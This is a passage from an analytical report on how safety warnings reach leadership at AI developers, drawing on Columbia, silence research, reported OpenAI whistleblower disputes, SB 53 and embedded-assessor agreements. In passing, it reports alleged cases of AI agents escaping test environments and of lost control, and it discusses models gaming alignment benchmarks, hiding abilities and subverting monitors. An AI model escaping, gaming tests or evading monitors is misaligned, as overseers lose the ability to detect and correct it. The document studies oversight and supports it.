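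In the earlier calculation, the caveat has a 0.34 chance of reaching the executive through three summaries. Suppose the evaluator also talks to the executive, and the conversation gets the caveat across half the time, independently of the summaries. Both routes would then fail with a probability of 0.66 × 0.5, or 0.33, so the conversation would nearly double the caveat's chance of reaching the executive, from 0.34 to 0.67.

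The assumption of independence is generous, because whatever makes a caveat hard to write, such as the evaluator's inability to say what is wrong, may also make it hard to explain aloud. If the talk succeeded in every case where the summaries did, the total would be only 0.5. The company could also reach 0.67 without any conversation if each summary writer kept the caveat with a probability of about 0.875 instead of 0.7. A rule that every summary must repeat the main doubt in the evaluator's own words might achieve that. This would take less work than it sounds, and it would help evaluators who do not know any executives.

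### The foam strike on Columbia

Informal requests failed before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, a case often cited as proof that formal reporting fails. In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long came off the external fuel tank. It hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle, according to NASA (2011). Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

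During Columbia's last flight, engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have been able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) traces three requests for such images, which went through phone calls and engineering managers, outside the mission's official route. The head of the mission management team asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images, found none and stopped the effort to get them. The engineers then had to show that the damage was dangerous without the images, which were the evidence most likely to show it.

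*Columbia* investigators counted eight missed opportunities, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The first was an e-mail from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, who asked four days into the flight whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, and nobody answered. Rocha later drafted a much angrier message about the refusal to get images but did not send it.

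The requests illustrate a risk of relying on informal channels. Managers could let them drop partly because no rule required anyone to answer Rocha or give the engineers a reason. The engineers had told managers what they wanted, but they had no right to a decision from someone who had heard their reasons. NASA later wrote a procedure for formal dissent.

Their analysis of the damage did go through a formal briefing, but it lost much of its force there. The engineers had estimated the damage with a computer model built on tests with far smaller debris. One slide's heading suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution. Near the bottom, the slide gave the foam's estimated volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test pieces. The foam was 640 times as large as anything the model had been tested on, which should have cast doubt on the whole estimate. In *The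 Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide and miss that lives were at risk. A manager then summarised the briefing aloud to the mission management team, whose members did not see the slides.

This is a particularly clear case of uncertainty absorption. But the slide stated the crucial fact, so conveying it did not require a private conversation. Someone could have put it in the heading. The final summary was spoken, and it left out much of what even a poor slide contained.

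The shuttle case shows that tacit knowledge gained from experience can be wrong. Early in the programme, engineers considered foam loss so dangerous that the design rules forbade it. Over the years, foam came off on many flights and the shuttles returned, so managers came to feel that it was harmless. That feeling was mistaken, even though it came from long practice, as does an evaluator's sense that a transcript looks wrong. Dunbar and Garud, in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, add that people at NASA were using two standards, safety and the launch schedule, which made the foam strike hard to classify during the flight. A manager who thought mainly about the schedule could treat it as a repair job for later.

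Engineers elsewhere in the organisation saw the danger, but the official safety staff did not. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the safety staff failed to assess anomalies adequately and often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. More informal contact between them and senior managers might have conveyed only reassurance, so the managers would have done better to talk to the engineers.

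### Whether executives decide better

It is hardest to show that the extra information improves decisions. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms whose loans were approved by senior officers and those approved by junior officers. If subjective scores are valuable, one might expect the approvers who used them to choose better. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because Argentina's 2001 economic crisis could have ruined sound borrowers too. Firms with good subjective scores also tended to have good accounts, so approvers who ignored the scores may have reached many of the same decisions.

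Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How organizational hierarchy affects information production*, studied a reorganisation of about 2,000 bank branches in India. Branches that became more hierarchical lent less, used more standardised loan contracts and had worse-performing loans. This suggests that a bank can lose useful information when it adds layers, although the study concerns who may approve a loan, not how often colleagues talk.

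Skrastins and Vig also found that hierarchical branches did better where corruption was common. A local manager who is free to act on impressions can use them to judge a borrower well or to favour a friend, and an extra layer of hierarchy makes favouritism harder. AI developers face a milder form of favouritism when a chief executive gives more weight to an old friend than to a junior evaluator.

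There is a hint of this bias at the Argentine bank. Senior approvers gave more weight to experienced officers' scores, more likely because they were familiar with those officers than simply because the scores were better, since the comparison allowed for each officer's general reliability. Familiarity may have helped approvers interpret the scores correctly, but it also means that a newcomer with equally good information had less influence.

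The value of the missing information is also uncertain in the case of *Columbia*. Furniss reported that Hal Gehman, who chaired the investigation, told Congress in 2003 that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. The final report was somewhat more hopeful. It concluded that NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle, *Atlantis*, at considerable risk, if it had learned of the damage early enough, so the images would at least have let managers decide whether to try.

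Even if every serious warning helps, executives also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose safety staff have 1,000 worries in a year, of which 50 are serious. If they raise 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the harmless ones, leadership hears 40 serious worries and 190 harmless ones, so only about 17% are serious. These numbers are invented too, but when serious problems are rare, it is common for most warnings to be wrong even if the staff have good judgement.

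The warnings are still useful, because a worry that someone raises is more than three times as likely to be serious as an average one. On these figures, investigating every such worry is worthwhile if catching a serious problem is worth the effort of more than about six investigations. It easily could be for a concern about a dangerous model, where checking means a day of rereading transcripts. Delaying a release for every concern would be far more expensive, and executives who did so would soon stop encouraging staff to speak.

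False alarms are another reason to treat informal warnings as leads and check them before deciding on a release. In the example, someone outside the evaluator's team could reread the six transcripts and repeat the attempts with different instructions. Suppose these checks confirm 90% of the serious worries and wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless ones. Leadership would then have 55 confirmed worries to consider instead of 230, and 36 of them, about 65%, would be serious. The checks would also dismiss four serious worries, so the staff who raised them would need a way to challenge the result.

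## Why staff stay silent, and what protects those who speak

Checking warnings carefully helps only if staff give them. The evaluator in the earlier example never mentions her doubts about the deadline. She may fear losing a good appraisal, a friendship or her job if she speaks up. Or she may think speaking up is futile because leadership has already set the release date and will not move it.

Staff who are afraid to speak up and staff who think it is pointless need different remedies. A ban on retaliation doesn't help someone who expects her boss to thank her politely and carry on as before. Leaders who change course after a warning show that speaking up can work, but an employee who fears her manager may still wait for a colleague to go first.

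A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the chance of changing a decision and the risk of punishment interact. Suppose an evaluator sees a 5% chance that speaking will change the schedule, a change she values at 100 points. She also sees a 10% chance that her manager will punish her for it, which she counts as a loss of 200 points. The expected benefit is 5 points and the expected harm is 20, so she stays silent. A policy that halves the risk of punishment reduces the expected harm to 10, which still exceeds the benefit. If she thought the chance of changing the schedule was 25%, she would speak even without the policy. Few people do such calculations, but a company that protects staff and then ignores them should expect to hear few concerns.

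### What studies of silence have found

Most research on silence comes from ordinary workplaces. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from a range of industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as complainers or troublemakers, followed by fear of damaging a relationship. About a quarter said speaking up would be futile, and slightly fewer said they feared punishment.

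If safety staff are similar, laws against retaliation address only part of what they fear. A court can order a company to compensate someone it dismissed unlawfully, but it can do little for an evaluator whose colleagues stop asking her to lunch because she delayed their release. Such exclusion may matter more for embedded safety staff, who work every day beside the people whose plans they might upset.

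Managers can influence how safe staff feel. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees who thought their managers were open to ideas spoke up more, even after adjusting for personality, job satisfaction and type of job. This seemed to be because they felt safer speaking. The link was strongest among the best performers, so a closed-minded manager may miss the most valuable suggestions.

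An open-minded direct manager may not be enough, though. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 people at a large technology company and found that leaders well above the direct manager also shaped whether employees thought speaking was safe or worthwhile. These leaders influenced employees both through direct contact and through how they treated the managers below them. An evaluator may trust her manager completely and still say nothing, because she has seen what happens when he brings bad news to senior leaders.

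These studies measure what people believe and report about speaking up. Someone who stayed silent never found out what would have happened otherwise, so her fear may have been mistaken. The restaurant survey also can't fully separate cause from effect, since managers may become more open when their staff bring them good ideas. None of the three studies shows whether the concerns people withheld were correct. Unlike restaurant staff, safety staff handle trade secrets, so they may fear breaking a confidentiality rule as well as annoying a boss.

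Evidence from inside AI developers is thinner. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps insiders find legal advice, has campaigned for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. People who choose to answer such a campaign are probably more worried or frustrated than their colleagues, so their reports can show which kinds of distrust exist but not how common each kind is. The same is true of employees who talk to journalists, and most of what the public knows about OpenAI's internal warnings comes from these employees.

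### The e-mails about monitoring

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reported that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed OpenAI's top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

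The New York Times saw the messages, so this evidence is stronger than recollection alone. The employees spoke up, and the executives replied, but the reason they gave was the schedule. If a schedule is a sufficient answer to a safety warning, staff who hear about the exchange will conclude that the next warning will fail too, at least until a deadline has passed.

Other employees said they had spent months raising concerns about testing and had asked about weaknesses in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They felt the company brushed these questions aside or acted on them too slowly.

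Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes all security reports seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but acknowledged "a need to move faster". Having these channels does not answer the employees' complaint, because their e-mails reached the executives and the employees wanted a different decision.

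It is harder to establish that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, though OpenAI has since provided some evidence that it might have. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company replayed the incident in October with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. However, OpenAI developed these monitors after the attack, when it knew much better what to look for, so the monitoring that the two employees wanted may have been less effective.

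The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a broader accusation, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are claims in a lawsuit, and ignoring signs is a different failure from missing them. If nobody noticed the signs, the fault lay in monitoring, but if staff noticed and leadership did nothing, futility becomes a better explanation for staff silence. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

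Staff complaints about security at OpenAI go back further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* relied on five people who said that employees had warned senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. If they were right, speaking up was futile even when the warnings reached the board. A company spokesperson answered that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of the article's sources said that in August an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

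So leadership did respond eventually, at least in part. A clearer example came in September, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. Cases like this are easy to overlook, because staff whose warnings succeed have less reason to call a journalist. But this one came after a public scandal and a pause in training. It shows that researchers can stop a release when leadership is already alarmed, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so under ordinary conditions.

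The New York Times also describes how Patrick Wardle, a security researcher outside OpenAI, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT logs. His report to the company's official bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws, languished. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey. A researcher without friends there might have waited much longer or given up.

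Which executive hears a warning also matters. Employees told The New York Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Altman might simply have forwarded a direct message about monitoring. Safety staff can waste a risky conversation on the most senior person they know when someone less senior makes the decision.

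### The dismissals of October 2026

Two days after The New York Times published its report, news of three dismissals gave OpenAI's staff reason to be afraid. By 1 October, when Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), the press was reporting that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, and Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

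The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI opened an investigation within weeks and suspected the three of giving information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

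OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. A week later, the company called all three to meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

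The case is harder to judge because METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the attack, so talking to him was at least partly Korbak's job. They talked on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. They protect against a stolen phone, but they also destroy the record that could have shown he had followed the rules.

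#### The researchers' letter

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak and argue that they had worked within the company's norms "as they stood at the time".

Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this with directors and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. He also checked with his reporting line and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The Wall Street Journal, also citing Balesni, reports more specifically that he discussed the proposal with one director and one senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

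If this is accurate, Balesni had better informal access to leadership than almost any other employee, but that access did not protect him. An executive can like a proposal without agreeing to everything an employee does to promote it. Neither the director nor the executive has publicly confirmed what they approved, so outsiders cannot tell whether they endorsed Balesni's contact with Greenblatt or only liked the idea. A one-line e-mail sent afterwards to record what the executive had agreed to would have helped both Balesni and OpenAI.

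Korbak's defence is that the rules were unclear. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and the letter describes OpenAI as developing its policies "in real time". He says he tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. The researchers worry that OpenAI has punished conduct that was normal a month earlier, leaving the remaining staff to guess what is allowed. They ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

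OpenAI instead accused Wang of repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail, according to her statement to The Wall Street Journal. She had received access for recruiting and says she later asked the company to remove it, but it did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it within minutes. The OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not say publicly what it did object to.

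#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

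OpenAI gave no details about the firings, because it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers say they got none either. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni recalled being told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He called the reason a pretext and invited the company to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns.

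#### What remains unproven

Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three passed on confidential information, or that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. The motive is especially hard to establish because both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have had clear rules about model designs and unclear ones about talking to METR's contractors. It might also have found a real breach and treated it more harshly because the people responsible were critics.

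The three had been outspoken. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". Korbak added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Because OpenAI did not dismiss anyone when these posts appeared, it can cite them as evidence that it tolerated criticism, and the researchers can cite them as evidence that the norms later changed.

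Comparing the three with other employees would help show whether OpenAI's explanation was a pretext. The case for a pretext would be stronger if OpenAI had only reprimanded colleagues who used Signal to discuss work with outsiders but had no record of criticism, and weaker if it had dismissed them too. OpenAI presumably has some of this information, but outsiders do not.

The company had reason to worry about insiders. On 13 October, US authorities announced that they had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The case makes it less likely that the company's interest in employees' contacts with outsiders is merely an excuse to get rid of critics. It does not implicate the three, who face no such charge.

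How the case affects other staff depends on what they believe about it. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible, because an employee who does not know which rule the three broke can avoid breaking it only by avoiding outsiders altogether. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the individuals by giving its staff the rule and examples of what is allowed. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, which offers a model, Anthropic employees should share information with METR's people except in listed categories, such as model architectures (the internal designs of models).

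In a letter of 29 October led by Representative Greg Casar, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, why it was a reason for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed others who raised concerns. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer. The lawmakers noted that its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring, as Constantin reported.

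The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it has not. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to host embedded assessors. thezvi argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo Research, another of the four, cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Staff can therefore talk to approved outsiders, but what they say may never become public.

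### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It legally protects some safety staff who report serious dangers, depending on who they are, what they report and whom they tell. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the law for employees of AI developers.

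SB 53's strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries from loss of control over a model, and a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls. Covered employees probably include dangerous-capability evaluators and monitoring engineers, but not a product engineer who happens to find a dangerous result. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes, the law is part of California's labour code, so it applies only to people whose employment contract falls under Californian law.

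A covered employee is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The employee is also protected if she reasonably believes that the developer has broken SB 53.

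The second ground may be easier to use. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to a million dollars for each violation. An evaluator who learns that managers skipped a test promised in the framework can report the broken commitment without having to show that fifty people might die, which would be much harder to prove. Detailed frameworks therefore give staff more protection than vague ones, which leave them fewer violations to report.

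SB 53 protects an employee only if she reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. A developer may not retaliate against her for such a report, or make a rule or contract that prevents it. A confidentiality policy therefore cannot lawfully stop an evaluator from taking evidence of a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, though SB 53 does not prevent the policy from forbidding her to send it to a researcher at a nonprofit.

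An employee who sues must first show that her protected report contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule would matter in a case like the three OpenAI researchers', where each side gives a different reason for the dismissals. It would not help them if the only reports at issue were chats with Greenblatt, since he is not on the list. Their complaints inside the company about models that humans cannot monitor might qualify if they described the danger specifically enough. A successful plaintiff can also recover her lawyers' fees.

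#### The anonymous channel

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. To use it, a covered employee needs only to believe in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. This standard is probably easier to meet than reasonable cause, which requires some objective basis. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and its response.

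The monthly updates required by SB 53 address the belief that speaking up is futile more directly than a ban on retaliation does. The executives who received the e-mails about monitoring did not owe the senders these updates, because the e-mails did not go through an anonymous process. If the employees had used such a process and their concern had qualified, OpenAI would have had to keep telling them what it was doing. The law would still have let the company decide what to do, so it could have written each month that it had looked into the matter and changed nothing.

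The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share it with that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. This exception addresses a problem OpenAI's independent directors faced in 2023, when the full board included the executives whom Sutskever had accused.

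However, directors who read a summary every three months could learn of a warning after the model has been released. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities only 25 days after announcing that it might. The law sets a minimum, so a company can send urgent reports to directors the same day.

Anonymity also protects people less in small teams, where the details of a report can identify the sender. The evaluator could leave those details out, but then nobody could investigate properly. If she trusts the ban on retaliation, she may be better off giving her name and relying on it.

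California's labour code, as enacted, also requires developers to give covered employees clear notice of these rights. Developers can comply by giving each employee a written notice at least once a year, which the employee must acknowledge.

#### Informal contacts outside the law

SB 53 does not require a protected report to be formal, though it does not specifically mention hallway conversations or direct messages. A covered employee who warns her boss over coffee has the same protection from retaliation as one who writes a memo, if the danger is serious enough and she can later prove what she said. The table applies the law's wording to the channels that safety staff often use, but a court might read the unclear cases differently.

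| What the employee does | Protection from retaliation | Updates to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Reports through the anonymous process | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the danger or violation qualifies | Monthly |
| E-mails an executive who has authority over her | Yes, on the same conditions | None |
| Talks to an independent director | Unclear, because the law does not list directors by name | None |
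| Posts in an all-staff Slack thread | Unclear, because only some readers have the necessary authority | None |
| Tells a colleague who cannot investigate | No | None |
| Writes to an outside researcher or a journalist | No | None |
| Mentions an early doubt to a manager | Usually not, because the danger is not yet specific | None |

The largest gap in legal protection is probably for early doubts. The six odd transcripts in the earlier example might be the first sign of a model hiding its abilities, or they might mean nothing. An evaluator who describes them accurately cannot claim a specific and substantial danger, so she would have to exaggerate to bring her report within the law. Staff who raise such doubts depend instead on how their managers behave and on any broader protection the company promises.

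It is also unclear whether SB 53 would protect an employee who speaks to an independent director today. One of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India from an employee. A lawyer could argue that directors have authority over every employee because the board governs the company, or that they don't because an individual director cannot give employees orders. An employee who wants to be safe could send the same information through the anonymous process before speaking to the director.

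### Other laws in force

Employees who are not safety staff can rely on an older Californian law, section 1102.5 of the labour code. It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of state or federal law, including SB 53. She can report to a government body, someone with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the breach. The section also protects an employee whom the employer only suspects of reporting. It would therefore cover a product engineer who reports that the company has misled the public about a catastrophic risk, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

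European rules cover more everyday disagreement. The European Union's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with its AI Act, commits signatories to let staff openly discuss and challenge risk decisions, maintain channels for concerns, and give risk staff enough independence and suitable incentives to estimate risk correctly. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The code also bars them from punishing people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, which include harmful manipulation, weapons, hacking and loss of control. The ban covers dismissal, demotion, bad appraisals and a hostile work environment, so it matches what the interviewees in Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin's study feared more closely than a ban on firing alone would.

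The code became enforceable in August 2026. Since that month, the EU Whistleblowing Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, provided that EU law governs their contracts. A researcher in Paris may have that protection when her colleague in San Francisco does not, even if they work on the same model and send the same message. New York's RAISE Act will add more rules for developers from 1 January 2027.

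These laws are complicated, and an employee can lose protection by telling the wrong person, even if the information itself qualifies. Kodama and Chen recommend consulting a lawyer before using an internal channel or going to the authorities, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations. That is sensible advice for someone with evidence of a crime, but an evaluator who only wants to tell her manager that something looks odd will probably keep quiet if she thinks she needs a lawyer first.

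## What safety staff need to see

An evaluator can only raise a doubt about something she has seen. In the earlier example, the evaluator noticed six odd failures because she could read the transcripts. A colleague who received only the 12% success rate would have had nothing to report, even if he felt safe speaking up and knew the executives well.

What safety staff can notice depends on four kinds of access. Technical access covers the model and its training data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Documentary access covers plans, incident records and draft risk reports. Social access lets them talk to colleagues, attend meetings and read internal chat. The fourth kind is access to leadership's time.

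AI developers have published little about which of these their own safety staff have. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began hosting embedded assessors from outside organisations, and the agreements had to specify things that employees take for granted, such as whom they may talk to. The comparison is imperfect, because assessors want to publish what they find, while safety staff mostly need to tell leadership.

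### What stays hidden without each kind

Without technical access, safety staff may miss that training taught a model to look safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, the standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Staff who test only the finished model see a good score, while those who also have checkpoints, the copies saved during training, can find out when the bad behaviour disappeared and what the developers had just changed. If the developers had added training examples that closely resemble the test, the good score is little evidence that the model is safe.

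The technical access that staff need depends on the claim they are checking. For example, Apollo Research plans to assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers, according to thezvi. The first is that training did not reward such behaviour, so Apollo needs training data and records of how the developers intervened. The second is that demanding tests do not bring out the behaviour, so Apollo needs the model and enough computing power to test it. The third is that models have not attempted it while employees used them, and checking this requires logs of internal use. The fourth is that the model's reasoning would reveal the behaviour, so Apollo has to read the raw chain of thought. An evaluator with only the finished model could work on the second claim but would struggle with the others.

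Safety staff who cannot see internal documents can miss a mismatch between their tests and the company's plans. An evaluator may test a model without an internet connection when the release plan gives it a browser. She may also dismiss six strange transcripts as a curiosity because she has not seen another team's incident record of the same behaviour.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show how much a reader can be given beyond the public version. For the February 2026 report, METR received the text of five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The draft review is especially useful because a final version may leave out objections that somebody has answered badly. METR also saw a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),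 METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had a great deal of other internal data, so its disagreement may not have come from reading the private report.

Without social access, staff miss problems that nobody has written down. They may see in a log that a test ran for two days, but need a colleague to tell them that the team had planned five. Colleagues can also say which of several thousand documents are worth reading. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

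Safety staff still need to check what colleagues tell them. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

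Unless safety staff get some time with leadership, they may never find out that executives have misunderstood them. An executive might take "below the threshold" to mean that a model cannot hack, when the evaluator meant only that it succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts. Even if her paper is accurate, she may discover the misunderstanding only when she hears his questions. In a meeting, she can also learn what he is deciding. If he is choosing between two safeguards, she may need to run a different test from the one she had planned.

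### METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried out an assessment inside OpenAI. According to METR, each sent one researcher, and the two tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA reported that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

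Such conditions protect the code well, but they make an assessor's days very different from an employee's. An employee can stop at a colleague's desk and ask an idle question. Someone who might mention an unreasonable deadline to a colleague may not mention it to an assessor with an escort within earshot.

In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report on the findings, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary could not judge how much was missing. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations. The people who could fix the problems did get the detail, which matters most for a company's own safety staff.

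The assessors examined the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An employee can check a fix the following week, but an outside assessor whose three weeks are over has to take the company's word for it or ask to come back.

Access to logs is of limited use without time to read them, and time was even shorter in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

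### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal. ITPro reported that OpenAI offered the four groups "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published account. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw chain of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and pays for computing, but does not pay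 Transluce or its staff.

OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the directors on the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so the directors could learn of a problem with an unreleased model that the public does not hear about.

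Apollo's team will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. They can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

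The list of approved interviewees probably works well for planned questions about how a system works, but it works badly for an employee who has an early doubt and is not on the list. She would have to tell the company that she wanted to talk, and after the October dismissals, many employees would probably decide against it.

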